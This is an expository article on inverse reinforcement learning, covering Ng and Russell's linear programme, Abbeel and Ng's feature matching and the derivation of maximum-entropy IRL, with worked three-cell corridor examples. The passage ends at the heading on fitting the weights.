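# Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and the rewards it estimates from trajectories

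## Inferring a reward from behaviour: the problem and its terms

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's reward from its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from the reward, a number attached to each situation, and searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in 1998, and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) presented three algorithms for it. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) introduced the maximum-entropy method (MaxEnt IRL), which fits a reward to a sample of recorded behaviour, and tried it on the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers.

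People want to infer rewards partly because rewards are hard to write down. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of motorway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the kerb, a mild preference for the middle lane and much else. Although both researchers could drive, they did not believe they could state the weights. A reward should also carry over to new surroundings better than a list of habits does. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) points out that a small change in how noisy an agent's movements are can make its old behaviour useless without changing its preferences. This second use requires a better estimate, because the reward must be right in places and conditions the data never covered.

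### The Markov decision process

Most IRL work describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, the probability $T(s' \mid s,a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and a reward $R(s)$ for being in each state. Some versions let the reward depend on the action too. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

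The standard toy case is a gridworld, where the states are cells and the actions are moves between them. Ng and Russell used a 5×5 grid, which the programmer Shaz-5 rebuilt in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*. The agent starts in the lower-left cell and heads for the upper-right one, where the episode ends. It chooses one of the four compass directions, but with a probability of 30%, usually called the wind, it moves in a random direction instead. If the random move is equally likely to be in any of the four directions, the agent moves in its chosen direction 77.5% of the time and in each of the others 7.5% of the time.

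A policy $\pi$ is a rule that assigns an action to every state, or a probability to every action in every state. The value of a policy from state $s$ is the total discounted reward that an agent following it can expect:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s,\ \pi\right].$$

An optimal policy has the highest possible value from every state. A trajectory is one recorded run, a sequence of states and actions $(s_0,a_0),(s_1,a_1),\ldots$

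A corridor of three cells, numbered 1, 2 and 3 from left to right, is much smaller than the 5×5 grid but is enough to work through most of the ideas by hand. The agent has two actions, left and right. There is no wind, so each action moves it one cell, except that a move into a wall (left in cell 1, right in cell 3) leaves it where it is. Cell 3 has reward 1, the other two have reward 0, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The optimal policy is to go right everywhere. An agent that starts in cell 3 then stays there for ever and collects $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \ldots = 10$. From cell 2 it gets the same rewards one step later, worth 9, and from cell 1 two steps later, worth 8.1.

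### Two kinds of evidence

The forward problem is to find an optimal policy given all five parts of the decision process. The inverse problem is to find a reward that explains the observed behaviour of an agent, here called the demonstrator (most papers say "expert"), given the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor.

The evidence can be the demonstrator's whole policy. In the corridor this is a table with three entries, all of them "right". In the 5×5 grid it has 25, including entries for cells that the demonstrator would hardly ever enter. Two of Ng and Russell's three algorithms assume such a table is available. It is the natural input for their linear programme, which searches for a reward that makes every entry optimal.

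The evidence can instead be a finite sample of trajectories, as most real data are. If the demonstrator always starts in cell 2 of the corridor, every recording runs 2, 3, 3, 3 and so on, and an observer never learns what it would do in cell 1. Ziebart and colleagues modelled Pittsburgh as a network of over 300,000 road segments and had about 13,000 trips by 25 drivers. Nobody could have recorded what those drivers would do on every segment for every destination.

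Trajectories record how often a demonstrator takes each action in a state, which a table of one action per state leaves out. A demonstrator that goes right from cell 2 nine times in ten shows that it prefers going right and, if its lapses are informative, roughly how strong that preference is. MaxEnt IRL uses this information to estimate the reward.

Both methods can be used with either a full policy or sampled trajectories. Ng and Russell's third algorithm works from sampled trajectories, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes as the more common situation in applications. Anyone who has the full policy and the transition probabilities can also simulate trajectories and use them as input to MaxEnt IRL. A comparison of the two methods therefore has to state what input each received, because a full policy specifies what the agent does in every state, while twenty trajectories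 may leave half of the states unvisited.

### Features and feature expectations

With three cells, a reward is three numbers. A larger world needs some economy. Abbeel and Ng worked on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, which would mean 16,384 separate rewards, so they divided it into 64 square blocks and gave all the cells in a block the same reward. Each block then corresponds to a feature, a number computed from the state, here 1 inside the block and 0 outside it. In general there is a list of features $\phi(s) = (\phi_1(s),\ldots,\phi_k(s))$ and the reward is a weighted sum of them:

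$$R(s) = w_1\phi_1(s) + \ldots + w_k\phi_k(s) = w \cdot \phi(s).$$

The researcher chooses the features, and the algorithm finds only their weights. In the taxi study, the features include road type, speed and number of lanes. Treating the reward as a weighted sum of features is a strong assumption, because no choice of weights will be right if the demonstrator cares about something that no such sum can express.

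What makes the linear form so convenient is that behaviour then enters the calculation only through totals. The feature expectations of a policy are the expected discounted totals of each feature along its trajectories,

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \phi(s_t) \,\middle|\, \pi\right],$$

and the policy's value, averaged over starting states, is just $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$. To estimate the demonstrator's feature expectations from $m$ trajectories, one adds up the features along each trajectory and averages the $m$ totals. Ziebart and colleagues leave out the discount and use plain sums. In the corridor, with one feature per cell, the trajectory 1, 2, 3, 3 gives visit counts of (1, 1, 2) and the trajectory 2, 3, 3, 3 gives (0, 1, 3). Their average is (0.5, 1, 2.5), so with a reward of 1 in cell 3 the demonstrator averages 2.5 per run.

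Abbeel and Ng drew a useful consequence from this. Suppose a learner finds a policy whose feature expectations lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's, $\mu_E$. Then for any weights of length at most 1, the true ones included,

$$|w \cdot \mu(\pi) - w \cdot \mu_E| \le \|w\|\,\|\mu(\pi) - \mu_E\| \le \varepsilon.$$

The learner does almost as well as the demonstrator by the demonstrator's own standard, even though that standard remains unknown. Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that their algorithm need not recover the true reward. Good performance is enough for someone who wants a helicopter to fly well, but it is weak evidence that the weights are correct, which matters to someone who wants to know what the pilot values.

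### Why there is no unique answer

A reward of zero everywhere is consistent with anything the demonstrator does, because every policy then earns the same amount and is therefore optimal. Ziebart and colleagues mention this degenerate solution, and it is still the stock example in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, an October 2026 textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues. In the textbook, optimal behaviour must satisfy $w \cdot \mu(\pi^*) \ge w \cdot \mu(\pi)$ for every rival policy $\pi$, which is trivially true when $w = 0$.

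Excluding the zero reward would help little, because many other rewards also fit the behaviour. If we write a corridor reward as its three numbers, the true one is (0, 0, 1). Going right everywhere is also optimal for (0, 0, 2), (5, 5, 7), (0.5, 0, 1) and (0, 0.5, 1). The first two are the true reward stretched or shifted, and one might reasonably call them the same preference in different units. The last two differ in substance, because they rank cells 1 and 2 in opposite orders. More recordings of an agent that always goes right would not help us choose between them. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that the ambiguity remains even with perfect information about optimal behaviour.

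Every IRL method needs a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit the demonstrations, and the estimate depends on that rule as well as on the data. Ng and Russell prefer rewards under which the demonstrator's action has a much higher value than the next best action. Ziebart and colleagues assume that the demonstrator acts with a particular kind of randomness, and look for the reward that makes the recorded trajectories most probable.

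### Scoring an estimate when the truth is available

In a simulation, the researcher picks the true reward, generates behaviour from it, hides it from the algorithm and then compares the estimate with it. The numerical difference between the two can be a misleading measure of how well an agent using the estimate will behave. The estimate (5, 5, 7) is off by at least 5 in every cell, yet an agent that adopts it behaves perfectly. The estimate (1.1, 0, 1) is off by 1.1 in only one cell, but an agent that adopts it prefers to stay in cell 1, and from cell 2 it turns left, away from the only real reward in the corridor.

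The usual remedy is to let an agent act on the estimated reward and count what this costs in true reward. Let $\pi^*$ be an optimal policy for the true reward $R$ and $\hat\pi$ an optimal policy for the estimate $\hat R$, and compute both values below with the true reward. The expected value difference is

$$\mathrm{EVD} = \mathbb{E}_{s_0}\left[V^{\pi^*}(s_0) - V^{\hat\pi}(s_0)\right],$$

where the average runs over starting states. *Stochastic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) credits the measure to Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*. It has the further merit, as *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out, of putting methods on one scale even when their rewards have different mathematical forms. The inverse learning error adds up the same losses over all states instead of averaging them:

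$$\mathrm{ILE} = \left\|V^{\pi^*} - V^{\hat\pi}\right\|_1 = \sum_{s}\left|V^{\pi^*}(s) - V^{\hat\pi}(s)\right|.$$

*Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) uses this form, which comes from earlier work by Choi and Kim. No policy has a higher value than the optimal one from any state, so when all starting states are equally likely, the inverse learning error is the expected value difference times the number of states. An inverse learning error of 50 may therefore be large in a world of 16 cells and small in one of 500. Both measures also grow with the size of the true rewards.

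For the corridor, with the true reward (0, 0, 1) and each cell equally likely as a start, the scores come out as follows.

| Estimated reward | Total error in the numbers | Optimal action in cells 1, 2, 3 | ILE | EVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5, 7) | 16 | right, right, right | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0, 1) | 0.5 | right, right, right | 0 | 0 |
| (1.1, 0, 1) | 1.1 | left, left, right | 17.1 | 5.7 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 1 | any | 0 to 26.1 | 0 to 8.7 |

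The definition leaves the score in the bottom row undetermined, because every policy is optimal for the estimate and the score depends on which one the software returns. The empty reward gets a perfect score if the program breaks ties in favour of "right", and the worst possible score if it breaks them in favour of "left". Ties on this scale are rare in practice, but near-ties are common in large grids with sparse rewards, where a tiny error in the estimate can change many actions.

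Some papers therefore also report a version in which the agent acts partly at random, choosing better actions more often but never ruling out worse ones. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which still uses expected value difference to compare its models with MaxEnt IRL, computes it both ways. In the randomised version, the all-zero reward produces an agent that chooses its actions with equal probability. This gives a definite inverse learning error, 17.1 in the corridor, which happens to equal the loss from (1.1, 0, 1). But the score now depends on the scale of the estimated reward, because doubling all the rewards makes the agent less random. Even the true reward no longer scores zero. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (2021) accordingly classes the randomised version as a score of the inferred policy and the ordinary one as a score of the inferred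 reward. It also uses a newer measure, EPIC, which compares two rewards directly but ignores differences that can never affect the optimal policy.

### Scoring predicted behaviour

None of this is possible for a taxi driver, because nobody knows the driver's true reward. Researchers can instead test how well the fitted model predicts behaviour, preferably on trips that the algorithm did not see. Ziebart and colleagues report the share of the real route's distance that the predicted route matches, the percentage of trips on which the two routes agree over at least 90% of the distance, and the average log probability that the model assigns to the drivers' routes. For taxis in Porto, Snoswell and colleagues add the difference between the features of the predicted route and those of the real one.

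Such scores can rank models, but they weight mistakes differently from the value-based measures. Arora and Doshi warn that two policies that differ in a single state may still achieve very different results. In the corridor, an agent that wrongly goes left in cell 1 and one that does so in cell 2 each match the demonstrator in two cells out of three. The inverse learning error is 8.1 for the first agent but 17.1 for the second, because going left in cell 2 also traps every agent that starts in cell 1.

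A good prediction score is also weak evidence about the reward outside the test conditions, and so is a perfect expected value difference. Agents with the rewards (0, 0.5, 1) and (0.5, 0, 1) both go right in every cell, so each reward has an expected value difference of zero when the true reward is (0, 0, 1). If someone then closes a door between cells 2 and 3, the first agent will stay in cell 2, and the second will walk to cell 1 and stay there.

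## Linear inverse reinforcement learning: a reward from a known policy

Ng and Russell start from the demonstrator's full policy and look for rewards that make it optimal. A reward does this exactly when it satisfies a list of linear inequalities, so they can search these rewards with linear programming, a standard technique for maximising a linear quantity under such inequalities.

### Which rewards make a policy optimal

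Suppose the demonstrator takes the same action, $a_1$, in every state. This costs no generality, because one can relabel the actions state by state and call whatever the demonstrator does $a_1$. For each action $a$, let $P_a$ be the matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that $a$ leads from state $i$ to state $j$. Let $R$ and $V$ be the columns of rewards and values. The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever $a_1$ leads:

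$$V = R + \gamma P_{a_1} V, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R.$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and the inverse exists whenever $\gamma$ is below 1. The entry of the inverse in row $i$ and column $j$ is the expected discounted number of visits to state $j$ by a demonstrator that starts in state $i$.

A policy is optimal exactly when an agent can never gain by taking some other action once and then going back to the policy. Taking action $a$ in state $i$ earns $R(i)$ now and $\gamma$ times the average value of the next state. The immediate reward is the same for every action, so it drops out of the comparison, and what remains is $P_{a_1}V \ge P_a V$ in every state. Substituting the formula for $V$ gives Ng and Russell's condition:

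$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \ge 0 \qquad \text{for every other action } a.$$

The inequality has to hold in every row. Each row of the left-hand side gives the margin for one state, which is the value of the future after $a_1$ minus the value of the future after $a$. A 5×5 grid with four actions has 75 of these inequalities.

In the corridor $a_1$ is "right" and there is only one other action, so there are three inequalities. The matrices are

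$$P_{\text{right}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0&1&0\\0&0&1\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad
P_{\text{left}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\1&0&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix},\quad
(I - 0.9\,P_{\text{right}})^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0.9&8.1\\0&1&9\\0&0&10\end{pmatrix},$$

and multiplying them out gives

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{cell 1:}\quad & -R_1 + 0.1R_2 + 0.9R_3 \ge 0\\
\text{cell 2:}\quad & -R_1 - 0.9R_2 + 1.9R_3 \ge 0\\
\text{cell 3:}\quad & -R_2 + R_3 \ge 0.
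\end{aligned}$$

An agent that goes left from cell 2 and then resumes the policy passes through cells 1 and 2 before reaching cell 3, where it stays. Going right instead removes one visit to cell 1 and 0.9 discounted visits to cell 2, and adds 1.9 discounted visits to cell 3. The coefficients in each row add up to zero because every path has the same discounted number of steps, so adding a constant to all the rewards does not change any margin.

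The true reward (0, 0, 1) has margins of 0.9, 1.9 and 1. The reward (0.5, 0, 1) also passes, with margins of 0.4, 1.4 and 1.

### A single lapse

A single wrong entry in the table can rule out all rewards except those that are equal in all three cells. Suppose the demonstrator goes right in cells 1 and 3 but left in cell 2. Optimality then requires $V_2 \ge V_1$ (from cell 1), $V_1 \ge V_3$ (from cell 2) and $V_3 \ge V_2$ (from cell 3). The three values must therefore be equal, which is possible only if all three rewards are equal.

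*On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) gives a geometric test for this, which treats the coefficients of each margin as a point. A reward that makes the policy strictly better than every alternative exists exactly when the origin lies outside the convex hull of these points, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. In the corridor with the lapse, the three points average to zero, so the origin lies in the hull and no such reward exists. MaxEnt IRL allows for such lapses.

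### Choosing one reward with a linear programme

When the policy does pass the test, far too many rewards explain it. One might try to exclude the empty reward by insisting that the demonstrator's policy be the only optimal one. But, as Skanda Vaidyanath's review of the paper, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explains, that still admits rewards arbitrarily close to zero, such as (0, 0, 0.001) in the corridor. Ng and Russell instead score the candidates and take the best one:

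$$\max_R\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{a \ne a_1}\left[(P_{a_1}(i) - P_a(i))(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R\right] - \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{N}|R_i|$$

subject to the optimality condition and to $|R_i| \le R_{\max}$ in every state. $P_a(i)$ is row $i$ of $P_a$. The first sum adds up, over all $N$ states, the margin over the next-best action. The second is a penalty on large rewards, with a weight $\lambda$ that the researcher sets, and it tends to leave only a few states with a reward other than zero. Neither term comes from a theory of how demonstrators behave. Both are heuristics, and Ng and Russell acknowledge, as The Gradient notes, that other useful ones may exist.

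The minimum and the absolute values can be expressed with linear constraints by a standard method. For the minimum, one adds an auxiliary variable for each state and requires it to be no larger than any of that state's margins. A similar method works for the absolute values. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, write the programme in this form so that off-the-shelf software can solve it. They are mainly interested in psychology and neuroscience, where later analyses may depend on the estimated reward, so a solver that stopped at a different local optimum on each run would be a serious problem.

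The estimated reward changes abruptly when $\lambda$ crosses a critical value $\lambda_0$. Doubling every reward doubles both the margins and the penalty. If any admissible reward has margins worth more than its penalty, scaling it up improves the score until some entry hits the bound $R_{\max}$, which only sets the scale. Otherwise, the best available score is zero, and a reward of zero everywhere achieves it. On Vaidyanath's reading of the paper, the best setting is just below $\lambda_0$, where the reward is as simple as it can be without being zero everywhere. Zhu and colleagues derive a formula for a penalty that is certain to give all zeros, and supply a program that searches for the largest useful penalty by bisection.

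### The corridor solved

Adding the three corridor margins gives $-2R_1 - 1.8R_2 + 3.8R_3$. With a bound of 1, the programme maximises

$$-2R_1 - 1.8R_2 + 3.8R_3 - \lambda\left(|R_1| + |R_2| + |R_3|\right).$$

Each reward can be set separately here because the solutions satisfy the optimality condition anyway. Lowering $R_1$ from 0 to −1 adds 2 to the margins and $\lambda$ to the penalty, so it improves the objective only if $\lambda$ is below 2. The threshold is 1.8 for $R_2$ and 3.8 for raising $R_3$ to 1.

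| Penalty $\lambda$ | Estimated reward | Summed margin | Better of cells 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1.8 | (−1, −1, 1) | 7.6 | neither |
| 1.8 to 2 | (−1, 0, 1) | 5.8 | cell 2 |
| 2 to 3.8 | (0, 0, 1) | 3.8 | neither |
| above 3.8 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | neither |

The policy is the same in all four rows, so the penalty alone determines which reward is returned. Two of the rewards differ only in scale and offset, since doubling (0, 0, 1) and subtracting 1 gives (−1, −1, 1). The reward returned for penalties between 1.8 and 2 can lead to different behavior. If the door to cell 3 were closed, an agent with that reward would stay in cell 2, whereas an agent with the true reward would be indifferent between cells 1 and 2.

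The recommended penalty, just below 3.8, recovers the true reward exactly. But a demonstrator whose true reward was (0.5, 0, 1) would also go right everywhere, so the programme would receive the same table and return the same estimates. No value of $\lambda$ yields a positive reward for cell 1, because $R_1$ has a negative coefficient in the summed margin. The method in effect assumes that a demonstrator who leaves cell 1 for something better gets no positive reward there.

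Komanduru and Honorio propose an alternative without $\lambda$. They require every margin to be at least 1 and, among the rewards that achieve this, take the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. For the corridor, their rule gives (−0.1, 0, 1), a fifth answer from the same table, which again assigns cell 2 a higher reward than cell 1. Their rule comes with a guarantee for when the transition probabilities are themselves estimates. With enough samples, of the order of $n^2\log(nk)$ for $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward it finds will very probably make the policy optimal under the true probabilities as well. This doesn't guarantee that the reward is correct, because many wrong rewards also make the policy optimal.

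### The 5×5 gridworld

Ng and Russell tested the programme on the 5×5 grid with 30% wind. The true reward was 1 in the upper-right cell and 0 in the other 24, and they gave the programme the optimal policy as input. According to The Gradient, the estimated reward became simpler as they raised $\lambda$. In Shaz-5's reconstruction, the estimate was close to the true reward. Zhu and colleagues later obtained a good match on a 16×16 grid.

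These results are encouraging, but the test suits the method because the penalty favours rewards like the grid's, with a single non-zero cell. The results don't show how well the programme would do if the demonstrator's reward were spread in small amounts over many cells.

The grid also has ties between actions, which the corridor lacks. It is symmetrical about the diagonal from the start to the goal, so going up and going right are equally good in the cells on that diagonal, but the policy table lists only one action per cell. Under the true reward the margin in those cells is zero, so a programme that maximises margins can improve its score by shifting reward towards the side of the diagonal that the listed action leads to, which makes the demonstrator's arbitrary choice look like a preference.

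### Rewards built from features

When the states form a continuum, a separate reward cannot be estimated for each one, so Ng and Russell write the reward as a weighted sum of features and search for the weights. State values are then linear in the weights. The condition that $a_1$ should lead to states at least as valuable, on average, as those any other action leads to is therefore linear too, and a linear programme can still find the weights.

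The algorithm needs two adjustments for a continuous state space. There are infinitely many states to check, so it checks only a large sample of them. The chosen features may also be unable to express any useful reward that makes the policy optimal, so the programme allows violations but penalises them. A positive margin $x$ counts as $x$, and a negative one counts as $2x$. The programme can therefore return a reward under which the demonstrator is making mistakes. This does not help in the corridor with the lapse in cell 2. The three margins there always add up to zero, so counting the negative ones double makes the total negative, and equal rewards still score highest.

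The test case was the mountain car, a standard problem in which a car starts in a valley and has to reach the top of a hill. The state is the car's position and velocity, and the true reward was −1 for every step until it arrived. The features were 26 evenly spaced bell-shaped functions. In Shaz-5's version, which makes the reward depend on position alone, the estimate captures the structure of the true reward. Ng and Russell also tried a reward of 1 in a goal area at the bottom of the valley and 0 elsewhere.

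### Working from trajectories

Ng and Russell's remaining algorithm does not need the policy table. It compares the demonstrator with a growing list of other policies, using only each one's total reward from the start state.

1. Estimate the demonstrator's feature expectations from its trajectories.
2. Pick a random rival policy, simulate it, and estimate its feature expectations in the same way.
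3. Use a linear programme to find bounded weights that maximise the demonstrator's lead over the rivals, added up over all of them. Where a rival comes out ahead, the deficit counts double.
4. Find an optimal policy for the resulting reward, add it to the rivals, and return to step 3 until the result is satisfactory.

According to Vaidyanath, this version requires a way to simulate any policy in the environment, a solver that can find an optimal policy for any reward, and a single start state, instead of a full policy. If the demonstrator starts in different places, one adds an artificial state that leads to each of them with the right probability. The method does not need explicit transition probabilities. Zhu and colleagues describe the original method as using simulation to obtain the demonstrator's full policy, but the linear programme in step 3 uses only the demonstrator's feature totals.

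However, the estimate depends on which rival policies are used. Suppose the corridor demonstrator starts in cell 2 and goes right, which gives discounted visits of (0, 1, 9). If the first rival always goes left, its visits are (9, 1, 0), and the demonstrator's discounted return exceeds the rival's by $9R_3 - 9R_1$. The programme then sets $R_3 = 1$ and $R_1 = -1$ and leaves $R_2$ undetermined. If the first rival shuttles between cells 2 and 3, the difference is about $4.3(R_3 - R_2)$, so the programme sets $R_3 = 1$ and $R_2 = -1$ and leaves $R_1$ undetermined. Unless the undetermined value creates a tie, the optimal policy for either reward reproduces the demonstrator's trajectory, and further rounds add no information.

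Ng and Russell tried this version on a continuous grid, a unit square in which each action moves the agent 0.2 in the intended direction plus some noise. The true reward was 1 in the corner where both coordinates are at least 0.8, and 0 elsewhere. They used a 15×15 array of bell-shaped features and 5,000 trajectories of 30 steps for each policy. The optimal policy for the estimated reward disagreed with the true optimal policy in 3% to 10% of cases, but the two did not differ significantly in the true reward they earned. The sample is large by the standards of real data, since 5,000 runs from one start state are much harder to collect on a road than in a simulator.

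Zhu and colleagues instead adapt the original programme to trajectories by imposing its conditions only in the states that a recording visits. They tested it on a 48×48 grid in which a single rewarded cell moves to a random place whenever the agent reaches it. They gave the programme 2,022 actions and the 48 times at which the reward moved, and the correct cell had the highest estimated reward every time. The test is easier than it sounds, because each segment of the recording ends when the agent reaches the reward, so the segment's last cell is the reward's location.

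### Matching the demonstrator's feature expectations

Abbeel and Ng kept the loop of rivals but changed its goal from finding a reward to finding a policy as good as the demonstrator's. Their algorithm looks for the weights that give the demonstrator the largest lead over its closest rival:

$$t = \max_{\|w\| \le 1}\ \min_{j}\ w \cdot \left(\mu_E - \mu(\pi_j)\right),$$

where $\mu_E$ and $\mu(\pi_j)$ are the feature expectations of the demonstrator and of rival $j$. Because the limit applies to the length of $w$, this is a quadratic programme, not a linear one. If $t$ is no more than a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$, the algorithm stops. Otherwise it finds an optimal policy for the new weights and adds it to the rivals.

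When the loop stops, no weights of length at most 1 put the demonstrator more than $\varepsilon$ ahead of every rival policy. The true weights remain unknown, and which rival policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator may depend on them. A person can inspect the policies and pick one, or the learner can draw one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring its average feature expectations within $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's. With the random draw, the guarantee for matched feature expectations applies whatever the true weights are.

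Abbeel and Ng prove that the loop always stops, and that with $k$ features it needs at most

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

trajectories to succeed with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 64 features, a discount factor of 0.99, a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible total reward and 95% confidence, the formula asks for about 100,000. In their 128×128 gridworld, a few trajectories were enough to approach the demonstrator's performance. Three simpler methods that copied the demonstrator's actions needed far more or never got there. Copying teaches a learner nothing about cells that the demonstrator did not visit, while a reward for a whole block of cells tells it where to head from anywhere.

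The weights don't have to be right for any of this to work, as the corridor shows. With the always-left rival, the first weights are about (−0.71, 0, 0.71), and with the shuttling rival they are about (0, −0.71, 0.71). Either way, the next policy matches the demonstrator perfectly and the loop stops. A simpler version of the algorithm sets the weights equal to the remaining gap between the demonstrator's feature expectations and the closest match so far, so late in the run the weights correspond to what the learner still gets wrong.

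The weights can still look sensible. Abbeel and Ng drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm reproduced all five. The "nice" driver avoided collisions and preferred the right lane to the middle and the middle to the left. The weights for this style were −0.077 for a collision, 0.032 for the right lane, 0.0078 for the middle lane and 0.0077 for the left. The "nasty" driver hit as many cars as possible, and the collision weight was 0.234. The signs of the collision weights match the two styles, but the nice driver's weight for the middle lane is only 0.0001 higher than for the left. Abbeel and Ng say that the values "generally make intuitive sense" but that their theory guarantees nothing about them.

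## Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning: a reward from trajectories

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm stops once the learner's feature expectations match the demonstrator's. Ziebart and colleagues point out that many mixtures of behaviour can achieve this match, especially when the demonstrator makes mistakes. MaxEnt IRL resolves this ambiguity by picking one probability distribution over whole paths and derives a reward from it. A path is any sequence of states and actions that the environment allows, whether or not it was recorded.

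The small corridor example shows the gap. Suppose an observer records 20 trajectories of a demonstrator who starts in cell 1 and makes two moves each time. This demonstrator is less consistent than the one in the earlier examples, and its reward is unknown.

| Moves | Cells visited | Visits to cells 1, 2, 3 | Times recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| right, right | 1, 2, 3 | (1, 1, 1) | 12 |
| right, left | 1, 2, 1 | (2, 1, 0) | 3 |
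| left, right | 1, 1, 2 | (2, 1, 0) | 3 |
| left, left | 1, 1, 1 | (3, 0, 0) | 2 |

With one feature per cell, the feature expectations are the average visits, (1.5, 0.9, 0.6). Any distribution over paths with these averages must give 60% to right-right, because no other path reaches cell 3. It must also give 10% to left-left, the only path that misses cell 2. The remaining 30% can be split between right-left and left-right in any proportion, because those two paths visit the same cells equally often. A model in which the demonstrator never goes left-right therefore matches the averages as well as one with an even split.

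### Entropy as the tie-breaker

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For a distribution $p$ over paths $\zeta$ it is

$$H(p) = -\sum_{\zeta} p(\zeta)\log p(\zeta),$$

with natural logarithms throughout. It is zero when one path is certain, and highest when all paths are equally likely. In 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed choosing, among all the distributions that fit the known facts, the one with the highest entropy. In the corridor an even split of the 30% has an entropy of 1.11, while giving all of it to one path has an entropy of 0.90. The principle therefore picks 15% each. Any other split would express a preference between the two paths for which the features give no evidence.

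Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention a more formal justification that treats prediction as a game. A forecaster assigns probabilities to the paths and incurs a log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the path that occurs. An adversary picks the true distribution from those that fit the data. The maximum-entropy forecast has the smallest worst-case loss. In the corridor, its average loss is 1.11 however the demonstrator divides the 30% between right-left and left-right. A forecaster who assigns 20% to right-left and 10% to left-right has an average loss of 1.02 if the whole 30% is right-left, but 1.23 if it is all left-right.

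This is a good argument for a cautious forecast, but it doesn't establish anything about how the demonstrator chooses. Inferring a reward from the forecast also requires assuming that the demonstrator takes better paths more often, in the proportions given by the formula below.

### Deriving the path probabilities

In an extended abstract on the method, Ziebart and colleagues state the whole problem in one line: maximise the entropy of the trajectories subject to the demonstrator's feature counts. Written out, it is

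$$\max_p\ -\sum_\zeta p(\zeta)\log p(\zeta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_\zeta p(\zeta)f_\zeta = \tilde f,\qquad \sum_\zeta p(\zeta) = 1,$$

where $f_\zeta$ holds the feature totals of path $\zeta$ and $\tilde f$ is their average over the recorded trajectories. The standard tool for such problems is the Lagrange multiplier, a number that acts as a price on each constraint. One multiplier $\theta_k$ goes with each feature and another, $\eta$, with the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1:

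$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_\zeta p(\zeta)\log p(\zeta) + \theta\cdot\Big(\sum_\zeta p(\zeta)f_\zeta - \tilde f\Big) + \eta\Big(\sum_\zeta p(\zeta) - 1\Big).$$

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to every $p(\zeta)$ is zero:

$$-\log p(\zeta) - 1 + \theta\cdot f_\zeta + \eta = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p(\zeta) = e^{\eta-1}\,e^{\theta\cdot f_\zeta}.$$

The factor $e^{\eta-1}$ is the same for all paths, and it has to make the probabilities add up to 1. This gives the central formula of MaxEnt IRL:

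$$P(\zeta\mid\theta) = \frac{e^{\theta\cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)},\qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\zeta'} e^{\theta\cdot f_{\zeta'}}.$$

The sum $Z$, called the partition function, runs over every path that the environment allows.

Ziebart and colleagues read the multipliers $\theta$ as the reward weights, called $w$ in the earlier sections. Since $f_\zeta$ is the sum of the features of the states along the path, $\theta\cdot f_\zeta$ is the sum of $\theta\cdot\phi(s)$ over those states, which is the total reward of the path when the reward is a weighted sum of features. Two paths with equal reward are equally probable, and one extra unit of reward makes a path $e \approx 2.72$ times as probable. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that the linear form of the reward is a consequence of the matching constraint. If the researcher also required the squares of the feature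 totals to match, the squares would appear in the exponent too, and the exponent would no longer be a sum of rewards for single states.

The distribution in maximum-entropy IRL is over trajectories. Gammelli and colleagues introduce the method as a search for a distribution over reward functions, but their equations maximise the entropy of trajectories and return a single vector of weights. The estimate therefore includes no measure of how many other rewards would have done nearly as well. Bayesian IRL, a different family of methods, does give a probability to each possible reward, but Gleave and Toyer say that it is hard to scale and had been demonstrated only in fairly simple environments.

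The formula is exact only when each action has one possible outcome. When wind makes outcomes uncertain, Ziebart and colleagues multiply the formula by the transition probabilities, which gives an approximation.

### Fitting the weights

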